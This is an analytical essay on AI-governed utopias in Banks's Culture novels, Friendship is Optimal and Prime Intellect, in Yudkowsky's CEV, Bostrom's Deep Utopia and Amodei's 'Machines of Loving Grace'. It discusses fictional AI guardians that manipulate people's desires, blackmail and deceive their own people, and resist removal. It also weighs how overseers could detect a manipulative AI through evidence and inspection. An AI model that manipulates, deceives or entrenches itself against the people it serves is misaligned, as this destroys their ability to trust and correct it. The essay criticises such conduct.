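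By the five questions, the protector god is in some ways the worst of the three, though it may seem the most respectful because people feel in charge of their lives. Nobody can consent to a ruler they don't know about, or vote to remove it. The dictator's subjects have less day-to-day freedom, but they know who rules them. Tegmark offered these as possibilities to discuss, and he describes drawbacks to each.

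### Rules without a ruler

The gatekeeper is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, a machine that sets background rules and otherwise stays out of the way. But somebody still has to choose the rules, and a commenter in the 2025 discussion described how badly this can go in Wright's *Golden Oecumene* novels. In them, superintelligences called Sophotechs prevent direct violence, protect property and let people do what they like with themselves. A citizen can become a compulsive pleasure-seeker or erase their own identity, and the Sophotechs will stop anyone who tries to intervene. Patents last forever, and a person who can't pay for food starves. Although the Sophotechs hardly govern, the people who wrote their rules fixed one political philosophy in place for thousands of years.

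Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, was meant to avoid this. He began by distinguishing what people ask for from what they want. In his example, someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine that knows this should hand over box B. Prime Intellect usually gives people whatever they ask for, while CelestAI is more likely to get them to want the box she already had in mind.

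Under CEV, the machine would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with everyone else. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they diverged or were too uncertain to predict. Yudkowsky wanted a lower bar for stopping something that people would predictably regret than for imposing a specific good they couldn't yet understand. If people's extrapolated wishes were for a different arrangement, the machine would replace itself with that.

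This design does not specify what a good life is. If the ancient Athenians had built a superintelligence and given it their most considered values, it might still be enforcing slavery, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think today's programmers had finished learning about morality. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who wrote the machine's goals. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he says the proposal "carefully avoids filling in any moral parameters not yet determined". So he might dislike the Culture, but CEV would allow it if people who knew more would want Minds.

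CEV addresses the worry about authors better than the worry about guardians. The machine could tell Ruth that a wiser Ruth would upload and then act on that prediction, and she would have no way to check it. The result may also depend on choices hidden in the method, such as the order in which people learn the facts, which can change their conclusions. Yudkowsky considered adding a human "last judge", whose only power would be a single veto over the predicted outcome. After that, people would depend on the machine having understood them correctly, or on its letting them change their minds.

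### How the governed could tell

People living under a guardian would want to know whether it was kind or merely manipulative. Good treatment tells them surprisingly little. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | kind) ÷ P(evidence | manipulative)

Suppose people think their AI guardian is equally likely to be kind or manipulative. A kind guardian would give them a century of health and plenty with a probability of, say, 0.99, but a manipulative one that preferred a quiet population might do the same with a probability of 0.95. Seeing that century would therefore move the odds that the guardian is kind from 1 to only about 1.04. To learn more, people need to see behaviour that would work against a manipulator's aims. If a kind guardian would let a large group leave with its technology nine times in ten, and a manipulative one only one time in ten,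 a single peaceful departure would move even odds to 9 to 1.

By that standard, the Peace faction is some of the best evidence in the Minds' favour. The Minds' admission that they caused the Chelgrian civil war, which killed billions, is also some evidence for them. The Culture's statistics on its own interventions are much weaker evidence, since the Minds have an interest in the result. The evidence that the Minds respect privacy is weak for the same reason. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations, but The New Atlantis says only that "it appears that the Minds do so".

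Banks's essay suggests two other tests, which he intended as checks on society in general. Because Culture citizens can change sex easily, more of them will choose whichever sex has the better life, and the imbalance will expose the unfairness. If most people choose to spend their time drugged, everyone will know that something is wrong with reality. These tests are clever because they depend on how people live, so nobody has to trust an official report. But they fail if the guardian has changed what people want, which is how Williamson's humanoids could pass both.

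An AI's sacrifice can also mislead observers. CelestAI lets the last man on Earth die unuploaded, although she badly wants to upload him. An observer could reasonably conclude that a rule binds her, but not that she is kind. She later uses the planets of alien civilisations as raw material because their inhabitants don't count as human.

Being able to inspect the AI's internal state would be better still, and one of the stories includes this. Caroline has no formal power over Prime Intellect, but she can see from its Action Potentials which arguments sway it, and that is enough for her to bring it down. This works only because the readings are accurate and Prime Intellect doesn't try to disguise them.

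Even the Minds may be unable to inspect each other. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* notes that in *Excession* some Minds drift far enough to go rogue and the Culture then destroys them, and infers that Minds can't or won't inspect one another before trouble starts. A commenter replied that they have probably solved the problem for systems less intelligent than themselves. If the solution works only in that direction, humans can't inspect the Minds, and their safety depends on the Minds continuing to watch each other.

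Readers of the novels have much more evidence than the characters do. They see CelestAI choose a different approach for each target, and they know about the aliens. Banks also assures them, in his essay and interviews, that the Culture is as nice as it looks. People who say they would live under the Minds are usually relying on that assurance, which no author can give about a real AI.

The 2025 essay tries to avoid relying on the guarantee. It notes that most of the novels take the perspective of Culture members and share their ideology, so it accepts broad claims about the society only when events in the books confirm them, roughly as a suspicious citizen would. It then argues that the Culture's people are too alike to be free. It finds no sociopaths, no cults that threaten the established order, and no one who has raised an army of clones, even though the Culture has vastly more people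 than Earth. It concludes that the Minds must control the population, most likely through its genes.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Banks's own essay says that the Culture has megalomaniacs, who mostly end up playing elaborate games, and that Special Circumstances employs a few apparently antisocial citizens. He lists many genetic changes to health, senses and pleasure, but none to political temperament. The argument is stronger on the clone army, since Banks allows Contact to follow and stop anyone who sets out to become a god on some backward planet. The essay making the argument also refuses on principle to explain anything by the needs of the story. But a novelist writing about a society of thirty trillion has to leave out nearly everyone, so the novels can't show how varied its citizens are.

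In *The Player of Games*, even the reader depends on an interested party for evidence that Gurgeh lacks. A drone blackmails Gurgeh into going to Azad, and what seems to be a different drone, Flere-Imsaho, looks after him there and watches how his values change. In the novel's last lines, the narrator chooses to reveal to the reader that it was both drones, but Gurgeh apparently never finds out.

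## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and its fictional sources

Even if the guardian is kind and people have good reason to trust it, they still have to fill their days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom became famous for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he assumes instead that everything goes well. People build superintelligence safely, use it wisely and arrive in a "solved world", where nothing practical depends on human effort and human nature itself can be redesigned. Bostrom asks what the point of living would then be.

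In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Nick Bostrom said that *Deep Utopia* "isn't trying to sell utopia". He compared tasks such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, which give a human life its shape, to the hard outer shell that holds an insect's soft parts together. He wondered what would happen to people without those tasks.

### From full fridges to plastic minds

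Medieval peasants dreamed of Cockaigne, a land where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. In *AI and the meaning of life*, an Independent article based partly on an interview with Bostrom, Cuthbertson remarks that a peasant would think we already live there. Because solving one problem tends to uncover another, Bostrom separates several conditions that people often lump together as utopia.

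| Condition | What has changed | What people may still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Post-scarcity | There is plenty for everyone | Work to produce it |
| Post-work | Machines do the jobs better and more cheaply | Keep fit, study, bring up children |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do nearly all of that better too | Almost nothing, for any practical reason |
| Plastic | People can also redesign their bodies and minds | Decide what to want |

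Wealth alone doesn't end work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that rising productivity would leave people with hardly any work to do. Bostrom told Greenberg that people now work perhaps a quarter less and have used most of the productivity gain to buy more. Much of what they buy is positional goods, which people value for being better than their neighbours'. Two billionaires can't both own the world's biggest yacht, however rich the world gets. In a post-work world they may still want bigger yachts, but they can't work to earn them because nobody will pay for human labour.

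This limit applies even in a plastic world. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that someone who could turn a mountain into candy by waving a wand still couldn't be sure of winning a contest that other people also wanted to win.

Bostrom worries less about the loss of jobs than one might expect. In *Deep Utopia*, a review for a philosophy journal, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls this loss "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could deal with it. "Deep redundancy" would make hobbies unnecessary too. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can condition muscles overnight, or to study if a machine can write a new skill into the brain. Bostrom even suggests that parents might slightly harm their children by insisting on "DIY parenting" when a machine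 could do it better.

Plasticity then removes the usual sign that something is wrong, because a person who feels useless can edit the feeling away. The question becomes whether they should. Banks's Culture is well past the first two conditions and most of the way into the third, since the Minds could do Contact's work without human agents. Its people could go much further into the fourth but by custom choose not to, and Bostrom's discussion starts roughly at the point where they stop.

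### Five rings of defence

Bostrom answers the threat of futility with what he calls "five rings of defence", the first of which is pleasure. He told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but may be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried some. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this kind of pleasure with a walk through the woods at sunrise, accompanied by the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. The walker would feel the thrill of discovery without having discovered anything, which strikes many people as cheating. Bostrom's invitation to try it doesn't settle the matter, because a strong enough pleasure would win anybody over, just as Williamson's inventor approved of his operation after he had it.

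The second answer is to give people something worth taking pleasure in. Bostrom calls this "experience texture", and his examples include beauty, truth and the traditional heaven in which souls contemplate God. With an improved mind, a person might appreciate art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Over a billion years, though, they might use up every kind of art worth having. Bostrom isn't sure whether they would, and suggests that they could adjust their standards of interest a little whenever they began to run out. This is uncomfortably close to what Peer, the table-leg carver in Egan's *Permutation City*, did to himself. Bostrom's better reply is to compare a life that has stopped growing to a "living kaleidoscope", with fixed rules but endlessly changing patterns. Williams, who thought that abundance stops growth, expected such a life to be much bleaker.

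Bostrom next adds activity, since some things may be worth doing for their own sake. *Book Review* gives the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. Few people would call his life a drugged stupor. But he probably doesn't do all of this purely for its own sake, since the walk also keeps him fit and the dog needs it. If a machine kept his heart healthy and the dog were just as happy with a robot, he would lose two reasons for going out, which may have mattered more to him than he realized.

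Artificial purpose is supposed to give people in utopia new reasons to act. A golfer wants to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a golf club, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve the goal. Similarly, people in utopia could adopt goals that rule out technological shortcuts, so that a machine couldn't achieve those goals for them.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive so easily. He imagines a world where people fully understand genes and training, and a computer can tell any weightlifter exactly how much they will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes then compete to follow the perfect programme, and one drops out of contention by missing a session for a mother's funeral. If everyone has a robot body, the richest owner wins. This would spoil contests that people follow for the result, but it would do much less damage to climbing or crosswords,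 which people enjoy even though others have finished the same climb or puzzle before them. Bostrom raises another complaint, that such purposes may seem fake because nobody needs the golf ball to be in the hole.

His last answer, social and cultural ties, is meant to provide purposes that people haven't simply made up for themselves. Suppose Ben wants Alice to do something herself, and Alice cares about Ben getting what he wants. Writing *U* for how well things go by each person's own lights:

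*U*(Alice) = *U*(Ben)

*U*(Ben) = 1 if Alice does it herself, 0 if a machine does it for her

Alice now has a purpose that no machine can take over. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if the speaker had an AI write it, even if it was very good. Bostrom thought traditions often work the same way, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept up the tradition.

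*Book Review* shows how contrived this can become. One person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber someone to save. The pledger also benefits, by having done the climber the favour of providing a purpose. A wedding speech is more natural because the couple would want it anyway. But in a plastic world, Ben could alter himself to be equally happy whoever did the task, making *U*(Ben) 1 in both cases, so he would need Alice only as long as he chose to. He may also come to prefer the company of an AI. Bostrom thought this might seem much less terrible to people who had grown up with such companions, and he found it hard to know which of our objections reflect more than our upbringing.

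These five answers rest on a more hopeful idea, that people now overlook what Bostrom calls "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there in the daytime but invisible until the sun goes down. He thinks people should give quiet values more weight once there is no more injustice to fight or pain to prevent.

Whether such a life would have meaning depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces some, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that is already there, and develops his own theory that allows this. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain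 how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty, which one would need to know before deciding that utopia was worth it.

### An unfinished telescope

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory deals with much the same problem, but an example shows where he and Bostrom differ. A woman has spent a year grinding a telescope mirror, and a machine could make her a better one in moments. Yudkowsky argues that there will always be more problems to enjoy, but that doesn't help her, because the machine could solve those too.

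Bostrom would change a person's goal so that it requires her own effort. If she wants to see the stars through a mirror she ground herself, a mirror made by a machine would not meet that goal. Yudkowsky would rather change her surroundings, so that powerful machines follow stable rules and otherwise do not interfere with her.

The difference will matter when Nadia's mirror cracks. In Bostrom's world, she can always request a perfect replacement, and only her own resolve stops her. Yudkowsky had warned against that kind of constant temptation, but his solution needs something powerful enough to refuse her, which brings back the problems of guardianship.

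As a compromise, Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and anyone who dies stays dead. Nadia could choose to work in one, but she couldn't lift the restriction whenever she felt discouraged. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer liked this idea more than anything else in the book, but he also saw that it needed rules. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse might regret their choice and shout for rescue, and someone must have decided beforehand whether to help.

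If Nadia is looking for a cure for a dying child, it would be monstrous to require her to find it unaided, or for a machine to hold back to protect her sense of purpose. The machine should finish the job at once, even though she will lose her project. Yudkowsky tried to design a world that would still give people important things to do once machines have solved such problems. Bostrom also looks for replacements, but he is more willing to accept that people may have to give up some of their values, and that pleasure and beauty could make up for the loss.

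### The 162,330th cup of tea

Bostrom reportedly doesn't care for science fiction, but he makes good use of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. He uses its character Peer, who is never bored by his carving but whose life is still boring, to distinguish boredom from boringness. The Spectator's review of *Deep Utopia*, *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), lists Egan among the writers who appear in the book, alongside Albert Camus, Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Robert Nozick.

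Bostrom also seems to allude to Peer in a joke. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, he argues that some pleasures are renewable and gives as an example "the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday". That is one more than the 162,329 table legs that Peer, Egan's carver, had finished. The figure is hard to explain any other way, since two cups a day for two hundred years would come to about 146,000.

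The joke is rather sly, because Bostrom uses the number to defend repetition, while Yudkowsky had opened *Complex Novelty* with the same passage from Egan to show how horrifying endless repetition would be. Bostrom argues that a Shakespeare play may have nothing left to teach after a few decades of study, but that the value of a cup of tea never depended on novelty. He may have remembered the figure from Yudkowsky's essay, though he could also have taken it from the novel itself.

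Egan's influence is therefore of the best-documented kind, in which an author names a work and uses it in an argument. But it is fairly shallow, because the distinction between being bored and living a boring life would hold without Peer, as would the case for tea.

There is much less evidence that Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky, Banks or Williams. The one clear borrowing between Bostrom and Fun Theory is the word "autopotent", which Yudkowsky took from Bostrom in 2002. The Spectator's list of guests includes none of the three, and neither Hammerton nor Cuthbertson mentions them in describing the book. Reviewers leave out most of the references in a book of some five hundred pages, so they may have missed a footnote. But their accounts don't support the claim that Bostrom built his argument on any of these writers.

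The resemblance to Williams is at least striking. Bostrom worries that people in a plastic world might turn into "pleasure blobs", and this happens to AnneMarie in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. But the idea of a life reduced to artificial pleasure is much older than either book, and Bostrom had a more familiar source in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He named it first when he gave Greenberg examples of well-known dystopias, then added *1984* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. He said that the average person would have trouble naming even one utopia, but he didn't mention the Culture, though this was an obvious moment to do so.

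### A fox, a pig and a space heater

Bostrom wrote a good deal of fiction himself. *Deep Utopia* takes the form of a week of lectures by an older Nick Bostrom, with handouts, a power cut and three friends who slip in to listen and later argue about the lectures at the public baths. Bostrom told Kirkus Reviews that his fictional self "turned out to be a somewhat ridiculous character". The frame lets him raise objections without having to resolve them. It also lets him avoid stating the meaning of life, because a dean cuts short the last lecture before he can reveal it. Hammerton enjoyed much of this but wanted a proper conclusion.

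Bostrom told Greenberg that the book had a "secret purpose", which was to give people in AI labs or governments something to read before they decided what the future should be like. He wrote so indirectly because he hoped to put them in a generous and playful frame of mind, and he thought their decisions might depend on their mood as much as on their arguments.

The lecturer sets his students two stories as homework. In one, told in letters, a fox called Feodor wants to make the world a better place and teams up with a pig to work out how. They devise an interesting scheme but never get very far with it. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer could see only the vaguest connection with the lectures. One possible connection is that Feodor has the opposite problem to the people of a solved world, since a great deal needs doing and he has almost no means of doing it.

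The other story is easier to connect to this report's subject. A very rich man leaves his fortune to the cheap space heater that kept him warm because he believed it improved his life more than any person did. His trustees must spend the money for the heater's benefit, but a heater has no preferences. They add an AI to it, and it gradually becomes conscious and then superintelligent. At the end, a character asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had wanted, early on, to become an ordinary heater again.

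The difficulty is that nobody can consent to becoming the sort of being that can consent. The story illustrates this with a case in which the reader has no stake. Most people have strong views about changes to their own minds but none about what happens to a heater, so they can follow the trustees' reasoning calmly until they notice that it would apply to them too. The trustees also create the wishes they then satisfy, much as CelestAI does with Lars, though they seem to mean well by the heater.

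Bostrom's earlier *Letter from Utopia* (2008) comes closer to showing utopia from the inside. He first drafted it around 2006 and was still revising it in 2020. The narrator is a possible future self of the reader, who begs the reader to bring it into existence by making life secure, expanding the mind and raising well-being. It barely tries to describe the result. Instead, it asks readers to remember the best moment of their lives, and tells them that this was no closer to its own happiness than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun.

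Unlike an argument that lists the same three aims, the letter relies on readers to supply their own evidence. It also presents a future that might never happen as a person they would be letting down. This is effective and a little unfair, because its only source is a narrator who badly wants to exist and whom nobody can question. Miah (2007) replied with a letter to posthumanity, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*. He said it sounded like a lovely place, but warned that what he wrote might make its existence less likely.

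Bostrom's fictional sources include his own letter, which anticipates even the last of the five rings. In the current text, its fictional writer says that imperfection in utopia is how people honour "the traditions and wishes of the past".

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought the book's biggest failing was that none of its stories is set in a deep utopia. He wasn't sure he could write such a story himself, about people whose lives an outsider would recognise as happy and meaningful. He considered writing one a fair test of Bostrom's vision, though the test favours lives that are interesting to read about. A quiet life of tea, friends and old customs might fail it and still be good.

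### Beside the Culture

Reviewers have related Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* to several other books. A review on a popular-science blog, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), likens it to Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* crossed with a dialogue by Galileo and a touch of David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest*. *Book review* (2024), on the Bayesian Investor blog, supposes that Bostrom wanted to make a "Butlerian Jihad" less likely, a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, borrows from *Animal Farm* to object that even in utopia some people will be more equal than others.

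The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doesn't mention the Culture either, but his readers repeatedly brought it up in the comments. One thought of *Look to Windward*, in which people surf on lava without a backup of their minds. Most citizens who die in the novel wake up in a new body, but another reader recalled the "disposables", who refuse backups altogether. They have in effect made their own lives a utopia-free zone, without needing a separate territory.

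Both Bostrom and Banks also use mountain climbing to explain why effort matters when a shortcut exists. Bostrom gives climbing Everest as an example of artificial purpose, and *Book Review* adds that a climber could hire a helicopter to reach the top, but everyone would call it cheating. In *Look to Windward*, the Mind that reassures Ziller about his symphonies makes much the same comparison. A mountain is the first example most people would think of, so without a citation this is at best a shared theme. The lava surfers are even weaker evidence, because the connection comes from commenters on the review.

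One commenter pointed out that the comparison is limited because the Culture isn't really a solved world. The Minds have aims they can't immediately achieve, and humans might still find some way to contribute. Others took up the reviewer's complaint about the missing story. One imagined a gentle sitcom in which friendly superintelligences let small misunderstandings run on because people would enjoy the anecdotes later. Someone else replied that P. G. Wodehouse had more or less written it already. Bertie Wooster has all the money he needs and nothing useful to do, and he gets into trouble over engagements and aunts while the far cleverer Jeeves looks after him.

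## The Culture in the essays and remarks of AI company leaders

People who run AI companies often mention Banks, though reviewers of *Deep Utopia* rarely do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the fullest example. In October 2024 he published a long essay on the good that AI could do, and he ended it by discussing a Culture novel.

### Five benefits and a rule about science fiction

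In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives several reasons why he had said little about AI's benefits. One is that people who discuss radical AI futures often sound like science fiction, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration. He thought this tone carried unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, and that the result often read like a fantasy for a narrow subculture.

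"Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei, keeps to the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its progress would still be limited by how quickly cells grow and people change their habits.

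His most detailed forecast is about biology. By his estimate, roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives over half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often:

10 × 5 years = 50 years of ordinary progress

10 × 10 years = 100 years of ordinary progress

He thought this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to 150. He expected neuroscience to speed up just as much and to cure most mental illness. In his third area, economic development, he imagined AI helping lift billions out of poverty. He was less confident about the fourth, peace and governance. He hoped AI could help dissidents undermine dictators and make courts more impartial, but acknowledged that such ideas might be "unrealistically utopian".

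In the last area, work and meaning, Amodei thinks a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. He might spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster, and it doesn't bother him that someone else is much better at it. He expects meaning to come mostly from relationships. Yudkowsky could reply that the bike example doesn't address his worry, which was about losing work that matters to somebody else. Amodei says less about that kind of work.

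Amodei finds it harder to say how people would make a living. One of his guesses is that AI systems will run a capitalist economy and give people resources for whatever the systems think is worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. The Minds might do something similar if the Culture still used money. Before he discusses Banks, Amodei also wonders whether the economy might run on "Whuffie points", the reputation-based currency in Cory Doctorow's science fiction novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*.

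### "A winning strategy"

Near the end of his essay, Amodei says his vision is extremely radical yet seems obvious, as if many different attempts to imagine a good world would lead to roughly the same place. He then turns to Banks's *The Player of Games*. In a footnote, he admits that citing science fiction breaks his own rule, but says it is one of the few sources of ambitious thought experiments about the future.

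The empire of Azad chooses its leaders through a game so complex that players' strategies tend to reflect their political and philosophical outlook. Gurgeh, a player from the Culture, defeats the emperor at the game. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game that a ruthless society designed for itself.

Dario Amodei argues, without relying on the game in *The Player of Games*, that the Culture's values win because basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to dispute and build on one another. He starts from the idea that we should stop children dying of disease if we can, then reasons that everyone's children deserve this equally and that we should therefore work together to achieve it. He similarly reasons that if attackers deserve punishment, punishments should be consistent. He thinks such reasoning eventually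 leads to democracy, the rule of law and the ideals of the Enlightenment, though he claims only a "statistical tendency" in that direction. He expects AI to get humanity there sooner.

Nearly all of this holds without the novel. The medical forecasts depend on how fast scientists can make discoveries, and the moral argument depends on what people find reasonable. The novel adds a picture of good values defeating bad ones in a contest, in which Azad's emperor is beaten rather than persuaded. The moral argument doesn't provide this, because an idea that is hard to argue against can still lose to an army.

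To support the claim that kind societies tend to beat ruthless ones, Amodei also cites the saying about the arc of the moral universe and a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on how competition gives way to cooperation. The investor Albert Wenger notes on his blog, Continuations, that Alexander's post is a story, so Amodei's support for the claim in this passage consists of two works of fiction and a saying.

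The claim may still be true under some conditions. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points in every round in which both keep an agreement. If one cheats, it gains 5 points that round, but afterwards neither trusts the other and each gets only 1 point a round. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The expected totals are

keep the agreement: 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

cheat now: 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

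Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when *w* is 0.5 or higher. Cooperation therefore tends to win when rivals expect to keep meeting. But a country that expected AI to give it permanent control over its rival would have little reason to care about later rounds. Powerful AI could therefore weaken the tendency toward cooperation that Amodei hopes it will speed up. Earlier in the essay, he describes the struggle against repressive governments as a long fight that freedom's advocates could lose.

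The Culture also fits some of Amodei's hopes better than others. He wants people to have long, healthy lives and control over their own bodies, as the Culture's citizens do. But he wants the rule of law and consistent punishment, and the Culture has no laws. The Minds do not appear in his closing passage.

### How Gurgeh came to play

The plot of *The Player of Games* is hard to describe without the Minds. Gurgeh is bored when Contact invites him to play in Azad, but he hesitates because the journey will take him away for years. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel helps him cheat in a match at home, then threatens to expose him unless he accepts the invitation.

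Contact doesn't tell Gurgeh that the Minds want to bring down the empire and expect his success in the game to do it. Azad's rulers owe their positions to the game, so an outsider who wins discredits them all. The emperor dies when Gurgeh's escort, the drone Flere-Imsaho, reflects a shot fired at Gurgeh. The drone tells Gurgeh why he was sent only after the emperor's death.

Amodei lists autonomy among the intuitions that he says make the Culture's values win. But in The Player of Games, the Culture wins by blackmailing its own player and hiding from him why he is being sent. A reader could conclude that the Culture's values win only when someone is willing to set them aside.

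In Amodei's defence, he was writing about what happens on the board, where Gurgeh does beat the emperor by playing in the Culture's style. But even the match is a poor test of the two societies, because the Minds chose the player. Suppose that values made no difference to skill, and that the Culture had thirty trillion potential players and its rival one trillion. The chance that the best player of all came from the Culture would be

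30 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.97

The figure for the rival is invented, and Banks decided who won. Azad's players have their own advantage because they study the game from childhood. Gurgeh learns it on the voyage, though with a Mind to practise against. The Minds could also have stayed away if they expected him to lose, so readers see a contest that the Culture had good reason to enter.

### The culture that catches on

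The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a less flattering explanation of the Culture's success in his essay for Sci Phi Journal. He argues that cultures usually spread in the past because they supported institutions that made a society rich or strong, as Roman culture did in Europe. Today most countries have settled on a market economy and a bureaucratic state. Their cultures no longer differ much in how well they keep a society running, so a culture's spread depends more on its appeal.

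The Culture's machines have solved every practical problem, so its citizens don't depend on their way of life for food or defence. Heath thinks such a culture would compete purely as a meme, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for an idea or habit that is copied from person to person. A meme can spread widely without doing people any good, as a chain letter can. The Culture spreads partly because people like what it offers and partly because Contact remakes other societies in the Culture's image. That work also gives citizens a sense of purpose, and so a strong motive to continue it. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, and says Banks tricks readers into sympathising with them.

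For Amodei, the Culture's values win because people who think them through tend to agree with them. In Heath's account, winning is little evidence that the values are right, since a shallower culture that was more fun might spread even faster. *The Player of Games* fits Heath's account better, because Contact arranged the contest and nobody persuades Azad of anything. Heath also quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects the Culture of believing that machines should run every civilisation, and who adds, "Fewer people want that." It is hard to see how Amodei's argument, which starts from sick children and adds one reasonable step at a time, would lead anyone to that belief.

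But Heath goes too far when he claims that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. Its Peace faction left rather than fight the Idirans, which would be odd behaviour in a society with no other purpose. People may also want to join because life there is longer, healthier and freer, and those are good reasons whether or not they help the Culture grow.

### The missing half of the title

Amodei's essay takes its title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", as Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* notes. The poem imagines people, animals and computers living together in harmony, with humans freed from work and returned to nature. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan meant it sincerely.

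Dario Amodei took the title of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace." He dropped the first four words, which describe guardianship, perhaps only to keep the title short. He also leaves out guardianship when he praises the Culture's kindness without mentioning the Minds, the AIs that watch over it.

On Continuations, Wenger reads Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as religious longing under a veneer of rational argument. The title sounds divine to him, and when he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom it most associated with the words "loving grace", it answered Jesus Christ. He also points to the essay's last lines, where Amodei calls the future he describes "a thing of transcendent beauty". Wenger sees the Culture as a civilisation under machine gods, where humans live in a kind of paradise but vaguely sense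 that a higher intelligence is playing with them. He sympathises with the wish for rescue, but warns that gods "may be impossible to get rid of" once people have called on them.

Claude's answer is weak evidence, since the phrase has Christian overtones no matter who uses it. Amodei also says near the start that it is dangerous to treat practical technological goals in essentially religious terms, and he dislikes AI leaders who sound like prophets. The AI geniuses he imagines have limits that gods would not, since they obey the laws of physics and wait for clinical trials. Wenger's warning about removal is better, because it would apply even if Amodei had no religious feelings. Neither Brautigan's poem nor Amodei's closing passage explains how people who changed their minds would dismiss the machines.

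### What other leaders have said

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), collects remarks about Banks by several technology leaders. Its sources include the leaders' own posts and interviews as well as articles by other people, and it helps to distinguish the two.

| Leader | Own statements or choices, as Boucher and McAvan report them |
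|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the series "brilliant" in 2018 and has also called it "formative". Said in 2020 that it shows how the universe would look after humanity had built AI and lived alongside it |
| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | Called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018. Recommended *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* in 2019 |
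| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Picked *The Player of Games* for his 2015 reading list |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon planned a television series |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None. Commentators compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture |

Hassabis gives the best testimony because he says what he found in the books. He singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*, and described the series as the best picture of life after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. But admiring that future needn't have affected how he tried to bring it about, and none of the remarks credits Banks with a particular decision or research idea. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said he had probably read too much science fiction as a teenager, but the example he gave was Hofstadter's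 *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a non-fiction book about minds and mathematics.

Musk has also borrowed names from Banks. His family office is called Excession, and the floating platforms on which SpaceX lands its rockets share their names with two ships in *The Player of Games*. (Boucher and McAvan describe the platforms as rockets and trace the names to *Excession*.) These names show that he likes the books, but not what he learned from them. His description of himself is better evidence of that, though it is an odd fit, because the Culture has no money or private property, and a critic quoted by Boucher and McAvan calls Banks a socialist and an "avowed hater of the super-rich".

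The abstract of Boucher and McAvan's article names Altman among those with a "declared" liking for Banks, but the article quotes no such declaration from him. It says only that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's plans with the Culture. Those plans involve benevolent superintelligence and great abundance, but many other writers had imagined both.

### From the Culture to *Contact*

Amodei's next long essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology*, had a darker tone. It begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, which is unrelated to Banks's Contact section. A panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation, and she says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself.

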